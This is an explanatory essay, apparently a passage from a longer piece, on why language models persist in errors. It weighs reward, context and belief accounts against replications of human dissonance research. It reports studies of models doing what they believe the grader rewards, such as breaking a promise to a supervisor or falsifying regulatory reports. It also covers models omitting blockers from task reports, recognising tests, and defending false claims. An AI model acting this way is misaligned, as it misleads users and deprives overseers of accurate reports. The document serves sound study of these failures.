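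A second answer is that one reply can satisfy a rater's preferences for both agreement and authority. When ChatGPT apologised for being unclear about tequila but denied having said that it contains sugar, it deferred to the user in tone while protecting its earlier answer. A rater with both preferences might well prefer this to a blunt defence or a plain admission.

Sharma and colleagues also found that corrections score much higher when they include an explanation. They gave the reward model used to train Claude 2 a user's misconception and several possible replies. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare statement that the user seemed to be wrong. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the false agreement, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. If explanations also raise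 the score when the mistake is the language model's own, a detailed defence may beat a short "You're right, I was wrong", while an admission that explains the right answer may do well. The experiment doesn't test this, since the error was the user's.

These answers suggest that preference training could produce persistence as well as capitulation, but they don't show that it does. On this evidence, preference training is a better explanation for why models state errors confidently than for why they defend them after someone objects. *Confidently Deceptive* also links preference training to confident errors, since it found more high-commitment deceptive answers after that training, but those answers weren't replies to objections either.

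### Grades that give nothing for "I don't know"

The objection from agreement matters less for outcome training, because in many tasks a program checks the answer and there is no user to please. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of grading by comparing a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest score should guess whenever there is any chance of being right. Most of the popular language model tests the paper examines use this grading, so developers who want better results have a reason to make models guess.

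Many rewards in outcome training give a model no more credit for admitting ignorance than for answering wrongly, including the 1-or-0 check that Olmo 3 uses for mathematics. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem: one gives the right answer, two give wrong answers and one says that it doesn't know. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25. Training therefore discourages the admission of ignorance as much as it discourages each wrong answer.

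Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing and should decline to answer.

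A checker of this kind could also reward persistence if it graded the model's reply to an objection. Admitting the error without offering a new answer would score 0, while repeating an answer with a 5% chance of being right would score 0.05 on average. But the model could also admit the error and give a different answer. If that answer had a 20% chance of being right, it would score 0.2 on average, more than repeating the old one.

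An accurate checker therefore discourages a model from leaving a question open, but it also rewards replacing a wrong answer with a better one. Outcome training would teach a model to defend its errors only if the checker missed them, or if a habit of committing to answers carried over into conversations that training never graded.

### What models learn about the grader

There is some evidence that outcome training can teach models a more general lesson, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. The run aimed only to improve capability and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

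It is rarely possible to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trying to please the grader or to do what its developers intend, because both aims lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no example to imitate.

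In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the coding task only by using it. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

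The researchers also used documents about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. This increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and weaker or uncertain in the other two. When the documents instead described users and OpenAI's leadership as wanting different things, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to any authority.

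Højmark and colleagues did not test how models respond when a user disputes a claim. If their result extends to disputes, it supports a conditional version of the reward explanation, in which a reward-seeking model defends its errors when it expects a grader to value a finished, confident result and concedes when it expects the grader to value honesty. Outcome training would then have taught the model to do what it expects the grader to reward, and defending errors would be one of several consequences. This would also make the behaviour harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test of honesty may concede during the test but not elsewhere.

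### Failures that models don't report

Newer models that carry out tasks for users show a related problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The company says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

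The inequality applies here with little change. If a missing file makes the task impossible, a report that hides the problem earns 1 − d, where d is now the chance that the grader detects it, and an honest report earns c. A grader that looks only for signs of completion gives an honest report nothing, so hiding the problem earns more unless the grader always detects it. But OpenAI compared finished models, which may differ in many ways, so the result doesn't identify a reward as the cause. The rates may also be too low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and he expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

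Leaving out an obstacle is also different from defending an error. A model that doesn't mention a missing file hasn't been challenged yet, and it might admit the problem as soon as the user asks. The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can often report obstacles when prompted. A model might also report every obstacle in its work and still argue with a user about the moons of Mercury. To test whether the two behaviors are connected, researchers would have to wait until a model failed to mention a missing file, ask it whether it had processed every file, and record whether it admitted the problem or insisted that the work was complete.

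## Explanations that need neither human habits nor reward

In both the imitation account and the reward account, a model has learned a particular way of responding to objections. A model could also defend an error without such learning, either because it is continuing text that already contains the error or because it takes its claim to be true.

### How one error leads to the next

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how this can turn a wrong guess into a false argument. They asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it isn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

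On yes-or-no questions such as whether a large number is prime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and checking whether a large number is prime takes a longer series of steps, so the first word is partly a guess. Suppose the number is prime and the model guesses "No". In ordinary writing, a factor usually comes next, so the model gives a high probability to tokens that begin a factorisation, and any factorisation it writes will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise have avoided.

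They tested it with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. The researchers then asked each model about the false claims in its explanations, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

A bias towards answering "no" could explain the results for prime numbers, but it can't explain those for senators and flights. The right answer to every follow-up question about the primes was no, so a model with this bias would have got the original question wrong and then seemed to recognise its mistake. On senators and flights, the models' first mistake was to answer yes.

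When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the errors about senators disappeared and the error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so they are less likely to commit to an answer with the first word. A mistake in the middle of the reasoning can still start the same process. When GPT-4 got a question wrong despite thinking step by step, its answer contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

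### Why a guess counts as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to explain why a model puts so much weight on a word it more or less guessed. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so it learns that P(prize | box opened) = 1.

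Now the model has to choose a box without the expert's knowledge of where the prize is. It picks one at random, treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about the prize's location. In the notation of causal inference, the model should use P(prize | do(box opened)), where "do" marks a choice made without the expert's knowledge.

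Something similar could happen with text. People who write down a politician's birthplace usually know it, so a written birthplace is good evidence of the real one. A model that has guessed a birthplace may then treat its own guess as if an informed person had written it. This explanation depends on human writing, but it only requires writers to be usually right, not stubborn.

Ortega and colleagues also invent a conversation in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. But its earlier claim is still in the text, and when the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers.

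Experiments with real models show that errors already in the text can lead a model to repeat them or make more. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models often repeated wrong multiple-choice answers that the researchers had picked at random and placed in the models' earlier turns. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, whether it was right or wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes on a long task when their earlier turns contain more mistakes, and that making the models larger doesn't solve this.

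Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect within single long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, run without a reasoning step, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, run the same way, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. But after an unsupported claim, about half of the larger model's next claims were also unsupported.

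The models' uncertainty rose at the start of a fabrication but halved within one token, while their disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A model can therefore show little uncertainty almost immediately after a doubtful guess.

None of these experiments involved a user who objected to a claim. An objection adds a second, conflicting claim to the text, and the context account doesn't predict which one the model will continue. The model might follow a long justification over a short objection, or it might follow whichever statement is more recent. The account is therefore better at explaining why a model elaborates on an error than why it rejects a correction.

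### A formal account of undetected errors

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to explain why models correct an error in someone else's text but not the same error in their own, which is called the self-correction blind spot. They try to prove that generating an error can make it harder to detect.

One explanation treats a model's own error as a small disturbance in its internal state and follows that disturbance as the model keeps writing. It assumes that the model forms each new state by adding a smooth change to the previous one, that no single step can magnify a disturbance without limit, and that one pattern of disturbance outgrows all the others. Multiplying the effects of the individual steps gives an operator that turns an early disturbance into a later one. The key quantity is the operator's spectral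 radius, ρ, which is roughly the factor by which the longest-lasting disturbances grow or shrink each time the operator is applied. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.64 if ρ is 0.8, but grows to 1.2 and then 1.44 if ρ is 1.2.

Their main theorem is that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, meaning that errors don't die away. They argue that a lasting disturbance also distorts the probabilities the model would use to evaluate the error, so it rates the wrong continuation at least as likely as the right one. If the disturbance fades, the model returns to its normal state and can detect the error. They argue that an error in the user's text doesn't cause this problem, because it enters as ordinary tokens.

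The argument depends on that last distinction, which is doubtful. A model also processes its own earlier output as tokens, so its internal state would be the same if a researcher typed exactly the same tokens into the same place. Petrova and Vejsiu therefore assume the difference between internal and external errors that they set out to explain. It also isn't clear why a growing disturbance should be harder to detect than a shrinking one.

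A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait" that prompt a model to check its work. It gives the minimum strength such a word needs as (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where strength ranges from 0 to 1. But the blind spot is supposed to exist when ρ is above 1, and there the minimum is negative, so any word would meet it.

The measurements don't settle the matter either. Petrova and Vejsiu report blind-spot rates above 60% for two models with ρ above 1, and below 10% for two with ρ below 1, but the models also differ in training and other respects. The paper also gives an overall rate of 64.5% for the four models without any correction method, but the individual rates it lists for them average about 36%. For now, the theory is best seen as a hypothesis about how errors spread.

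### Defending a claim that seems true

A model may simply hold a false belief. According to Kalai and colleagues, if a model can't distinguish certain false statements from facts, the statistics of pretraining will lead it to produce some of them. When a user objects to one of these statements, the model may defend it for the same reason it would defend a true one.

Suppose a model gives its claim a 95% chance of being true, and that users object to 10% of true claims and 60% of false ones (all invented figures). After an objection, the chance that the claim is true is

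0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.76

The model's initial confidence in the claim was about 2.94 in log-odds, and the objection lowered it by about 1.79, so the claim is still more likely to be true than false. Standing by it is reasonable given this information, even if the claim happens to be false. If the model had started at 70%, the same objection would have lowered its confidence to 28%, and the model should have conceded. The calculation doesn't involve reputation, embarrassment or a reward for sounding sure.

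Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, provide evidence that something like belief controls whether a model takes back an answer. They collected wrong answers from three small chat models, keeping only those that the model contradicted when answering separate questions. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked directly. They then let each model continue writing after its wrong answer. The models retracted at most 26% of these answers, and in one case only 1.5%.

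Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats an answer as correct. The probe predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answers were actually correct. When they shifted the internal activity towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. When they shifted it towards "correct", retractions almost disappeared. The internal signal therefore helps cause retractions as well as predicting them.

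This belief is momentary, since it can contradict what the same model says in a separate conversation. The experiments don't show where the belief comes from. The model may treat the answer as true because it has just written it, in which case the context account and the belief account describe parts of the same process. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract answers more often, and no user challenged the answers in their experiments.

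### Inventing reasons for a false belief

A mistaken belief can also explain why a model invents facts. If a model assumes that Mercury has a moon and a user denies it, the model may invent an obscure companion body to explain the denial.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that a probe could often predict a chat model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. They then altered the internal activity of models that had answered correctly, pushing them towards the wrong answer. Some of the models made up facts to support that answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about Messi seem plausible. In other cases the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

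The probes worked less well on logic problems, where the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, altering the activity rarely changed the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) made models defend requests that no one had made. Ou altered the internal activity of six reasoning models so that, for example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would respond as if asked for one about a quark. When the models had to repeat the request word for word, they gave the inserted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou could reliably score the haikus from four of the models. Even when the prompt contained a warning that named the real topic, only 3% of these haikus were about that topic alone.

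Ou examined the reasoning of one model more closely. In 29% of the cases with a warning, the model invented something the user had done, such as making a mistake or correcting an earlier request. In the rest, it just asserted the inserted topic. These inventions became more common as the warnings became more explicit, from 8% after a vague warning to 46% after one that named the real topic. A clearer contradiction may just call for more explanation, although the pattern resembles a person becoming more defensive under pressure.

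In a comparison test, Ou put the other topic into the prompt as ordinary text. In six of eight cases, the same model then followed a warning that named the original topic. So the inserted belief was harder to correct than a written request, which fits the belief account better than the context account. The model also had no earlier statement of its own to defend.

But the models were defending a mistaken view of what the user wanted, not a factual claim, and their internal state was artificial. Ou also found that the effect was weak in a model without reasoning training, so some part of post-training may contribute to it.

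### The difference that authorship makes

Both simple accounts have trouble explaining why a model would treat its own claims differently from identical claims made by others. On the first account, the words in a conversation influence what comes next, so the same words should have the same influence whoever wrote them. On the second, a model defends whatever it takes to be true, so it should defend someone else's claim as readily as its own.

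Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that authorship does affect how models rate material. They asked ten models to rate actions and computer code, presented either in a user's message or as part of the model's own earlier output. Across several kinds of task, the models tended to rate the same material as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, their ratings separated working code from faulty code with a score of 0.99 when the code came from the user, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

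The effect was strongest for material that the model had generated itself. It was often much weaker or absent when the researchers put another model's code in the same position, so the position alone can't explain it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, all ten models rated text higher when its label named them as the author than when it named another author. The effect of a stated author may therefore depend on what the model is judging.

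Supporters of the context account could reply that the speaker's name and the position of a message are also part of the context, and that a model may have learned that speakers usually agree with themselves. But that is a human habit, so this explanation becomes a version of the imitation account. Supporters of the belief account could say that writing something creates a temporary belief in it, which is absent when the model sees the same text in a new conversation. They would still have to explain why another model's code, placed in the same position, often has so little effect.

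Models may have some way of recognising their own output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an unlikely word into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers had also added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often claimed that it had meant to write the word.

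A convenient way to study persistence is to write a false claim into a model's earlier turn and then object to it. But if the model can detect that it didn't write the claim, it may abandon it more easily than an error it really made.

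## How well the human findings on dissonance and escalation have held up

The imitation account assumes that people often defend their errors, and psychology offers two well-known reasons why they might. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and that they may change an attitude to relieve it. Someone who has argued for a false claim can avoid this discomfort by continuing to believe it. The other reason is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Many of the original experiments on these ideas were small, and when researchers repeated them with more people or better controls, some of the effects shrank and others disappeared.

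### Arguing for something one opposes

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer later asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among students paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 in a control group who hadn't told anyone anything. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. In their view, the students paid $1 lacked such a reason, so they relieved the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

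Psychologists call this design induced compliance, because the experimenter gets people to act against their own attitudes. In most later studies, students write an essay supporting a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, instead of telling a lie. Rather than varying the payment, the experimenter tells some students to write the essay (low choice) and reminds others that they are free to refuse (high choice). According to the theory, students who felt free can't blame the experimenter, so they should move further towards the position they argued for.

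The induced-compliance effect seemed to be one of the strongest in the field. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, had put its size at d = 0.81 and d = 0.51. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far. The team based it on a 1983 experiment with only 10 people in each condition and a reported d of 2.40. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the team fixed the design and the main analyses before collecting data.

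In most laboratories, students read that a university committee was considering a large increase in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the increase after a reminder that taking part was voluntary. A second group wrote the same arguments because they were told to. A third group, who also had a free choice, suggested other topics for the committee to investigate. Everyone then rated the proposed increase from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning more support. Most students had rated it at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much those students' ratings changed.

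| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 students. The reminder made students feel freer but didn't affect their attitudes. The effect of choice was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect in the predicted direction is probably very small. The result stayed the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who hadn't followed the essay instructions, and it didn't differ significantly between laboratories.

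Writing an essay in favor of the policy made students more supportive of it than writing about another topic did (d = 0.26). The difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and on average the students who argued for the policy still firmly opposed it.

Dissonance could explain this smaller effect, since Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and gave no special role to choice. But the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Vaidis and colleagues point out that the essay writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, which fits dissonance better. However, the students who felt most conflicted supported the policy least, and adjusting for these feelings made the essay's effect look larger. If discomfort had caused the attitude change, the effect should have shrunk.

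### The dispute over the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who defend the theory, objected that the low-choice group had felt too free. Its average of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt dissonance too and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice group. In the replication team's reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that most earlier studies had lower averages. But in nine others the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

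Other commentators reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. This is only a correlation, and Sleegers and colleagues note that students with strong opinions might feel less free when writing against them and also be harder to persuade. The relationship was also reversed among students who wrote on other topics, which the theory doesn't explain.

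Critics suggested several other reasons for the missing effect, including the pandemic, a nervous experimenter in a training video and the short unrelated task that came before the essay. On the unrelated task, Sleegers and colleagues point out that people have nearly always just been doing something else, such as washing dishes. If a short task is enough to remove the effect, it can't matter much in daily life. An effect this fragile would also be unlikely to have shaped much of what people write.

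The older evidence also looks weak because the studies were small. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied choice. These had a median of 13.5 people per condition, and none had a preregistered analysis. With two groups of that size, a difference usually reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If the true effect were 0.2, every significant result in the predicted direction would overstate it about fourfold or more. Journals tend to publish significant results, so a meta-analysis of the published studies would also overstate the effect.

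### Choosing between two similar things

In another classic dissonance experiment, people rate several objects, freely choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. According to dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about having given up the rejected object's good features, so they play them down.

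In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that this gap would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes an object, and the choice gives extra information about which object they prefer.

Suppose a person rates two posters at 5, but their true liking is 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. They choose the one they like more 80% of the time. If their ratings after the choice are accurate on average, the chosen poster will average 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3 and the rejected one 4.7, a gap of 0.6 even though their liking for each poster hasn't changed.

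Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. The choice couldn't have influenced ratings that came before it, yet the gap between the chosen and rejected items still widened from the first rating to the second. Researchers had therefore counted a statistical artefact as evidence of dissonance in many earlier experiments. Some real effect probably remains, since a 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues that covered only experiments without this problem found an effect size (d) of about 0.4.

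*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that research on cultural differences in dissonance has relied mainly on this design. Partly because of the doubts about the design, the paper sets out a plan to test for cultural differences in the Vaidis data instead.

### The group that expected a flood

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes people who seem to have defended a false claim. Dorothy Martin predicted that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that aliens would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group posing as believers. They reported that when nothing happened, members who had avoided publicity held on to their beliefs and began seeking converts.

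In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. The notes and other documents show the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. In August 1954, Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, wrote to editors about the prophecy. The book says apparently no editor published the letter, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September. In the notes, Festinger and Schachter described Laughead and another member vigorously trying to convert five teenage boys before the predicted date.

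Kelly also found that the belief didn't last. The group broke up, and Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, and none of the volumes defends the prediction.

The researchers had also influenced events. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual role. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and left the house. He soon came back and announced that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

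Kelly accepts that members kept their belief for at least a few days. This is still relevant to chatbots, because even a few minutes would count as persistence in a conversation. But the group's behaviour is poor evidence of what people do without interference. Kelly also cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions didn't lead to the increase in recruiting that Festinger's team had described.

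Some of the replies defend the theory more than the book. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, argues in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too much on recruiting, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. Gulyas doesn't think the study's flaws undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance. Martin also didn't plainly admit error in her retraction. She changed what she had claimed by saying that she hadn't expected a physical rescue, much as ChatGPT changed what it had claimed by denying that it had suggested tequila contains sugar.

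Eddie Harmon-Jones responded to a *New Yorker* article about these disputes and complained that it had ignored criticisms from two dissonance researchers. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* mainly argues that the theory never predicted that belief always grows stronger after a failure. The 1956 book set five conditions for this to happen. People must hold the belief with deep conviction, have taken steps that are hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have done so. Few everyday mistakes meet all five conditions. Someone who gets a date wrong in an online argument has usually given up nothing for it and has no fellow believers, so even the original theory gives little reason to expect them to become more convinced.

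Harmon-Jones's side also points to thousands of other findings that fit the theory. Sleegers and colleagues answer that hundreds of small experiments can agree and still be wrong, as psychologists have discovered in other areas. Newer real-life cases don't settle the matter either. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Dissonance, Cognitive Dissonance, and the Measles* uses the example of a measles outbreak in West Texas. The *Texas Tribune* reported that local Mennonites had hardened their views on vaccines after the outbreak. Dissonance might explain this, but so might loyalty to a community that outsiders were blaming.

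In a forum discussion of Kelly's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one commenter noticed that if the paper is right, Festinger's team behaved as their own theory predicts. They made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then promoted it widely. But they could have done this to advance their careers, without feeling any dissonance.

### Putting more money into a failing choice

The standard experiment on escalation comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, which Barry Staw published in 1976. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company with two divisions. Half of them decided which division would get $10 million for research, while the others learned that a previous officer had made the decision. All the students read that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

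Students gave a failing division about $13.1 million on average when they had chosen it themselves and about $9.4 million when someone else had. When the division had succeeded, the figures were $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failure they are responsible for because they want to justify their first decision.

Chen and Risen's criticism suggests another explanation. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was better, while some who inherited a choice would have picked the other. This may account for part of the difference, but the same preference should also have raised investment after a success, where the gap was only about $0.8 million, compared with $3.6 million after a failure. Prior preference could explain the full difference only if it mattered much more when the division was doing badly.

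*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, pooled more than three decades of escalation research. It covered project features, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and organisational structure. On average, people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent more. The results supported several explanations, including self-justification. But the meta-analyses of induced compliance also looked convincing until someone ran a large replication, and no one seems to have repeated Staw's task on a similar scale.

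The smaller attempts have had mixed results. In 1993 Scott Armstrong and colleagues reported seven comparisons, mostly about marketing decisions, with 365 people, and found little sign of escalation.

A related effect has held up better. People are more willing to continue with something if they have already paid for it, even though they can't get the money back. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples. They asked participants to imagine having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day. People were somewhat more likely to say they would go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free (d of about 0.3).

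Continuing with a failing project is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a product that will earn only $5 million, and finishing it would cost another $2 million. The company loses $5 million overall if it finishes and $8 million if it stops. A manager may also know something that outsiders don't, or have good reason to blame a bad year on luck.

Persisting can also benefit the manager while harming the company. If superiors treat a change of course as proof that the first decision was poor, continuing may be safer for the manager. This motive is reward, so imitation and post-training partly overlap as explanations of why models defend their errors. People may defend errors in writing because their readers punish admissions, and a model could learn the habit from their text without facing that punishment itself.

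### Beliefs that survive a correction

Researchers who study belief perseverance look at what people believe after they learn that their evidence was false. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, then admitted that they had decided these scores in advance. Students who had heard the high score still had a higher opinion of their own ability at the task than students who had heard the low one. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how a false impression can persist.

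A 1980 study by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross suggests why this happens. People read invented case histories implying that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. Many kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictional, and the effect was stronger among those who had written an explanation for it. When people explain a belief, they think of reasons that don't depend on the original evidence, and these reasons still seem sound after the evidence is discredited. People can therefore keep a belief without feeling discomfort or wanting to save face.

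In 2007 Cathy McFarland and colleagues reproduced the original belief perseverance effect, but it disappeared when they told people that both the test and their score were meaningless. The effect therefore seems real, but a thorough correction can remove it.

A stronger claim is that corrections can make people believe a falsehood more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" in 2010. In their best-known example, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion.

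In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested over 10,100 participants, and corrections didn't backfire on any of the 52 issues they covered, according to Armitage's *The Famous Study on Why Facts Don't Change Minds* (2026). Nyhan has since argued that backfire doesn't explain why political misperceptions last. But Wood and Porter's participants were answering survey questions in private, and most had never publicly committed themselves to the false claim, so they had less to lose than someone who has just made the claim in front of others.

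### What the imitation account can take from this

The findings differ in how well they have held up and in how closely they resemble a person defending an error.

| Finding | Standing | Bearing on defending an error |
|---|---|---|
| People keep part of a belief after learning that its basis was false | Firm | Someone can sincerely defend a discredited claim, using reasons they thought of earlier |
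| Money already spent makes people more willing to continue | Firm, but small | Indirect, since it concerns spending |
| People invest more in a failure they are responsible for | Weaker than taught | Closest to defending one's own decision |
| People like something more after choosing it | Weaker than taught | Committing to an answer might slightly raise confidence in it |
| Arguing for a position increases support for it | Weaker than taught | Defending a claim may make it more convincing to the person defending it |
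| This increase depends on feeling free to refuse | In doubt | The need to justify a free choice may matter little |
| Believers recruit more after a prophecy fails | In doubt | The best-known story of people doubling down is unreliable |
| Corrections strengthen false beliefs | In doubt | Objections don't usually make people surer |

Even the firm findings don't measure how often people defend false claims in writing, which the imitation account depends on. A language model learns from text, and a change in people's private attitudes may not affect what they write. The students who moved half a point towards higher tuition fees did so on a rating scale, and even a much larger shift on that scale wouldn't have taught a model how to answer an objection.

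A pattern can also be common in text even if the laboratory effect is weak or absent. Kelly notes that *When Prophecy Fails* inspired a novel, stage productions and a progressive metal album. If a model is trained on many stories about people who become more committed to a belief after it is disproved, it can learn to continue such stories, whether or not Martin's followers behaved that way.

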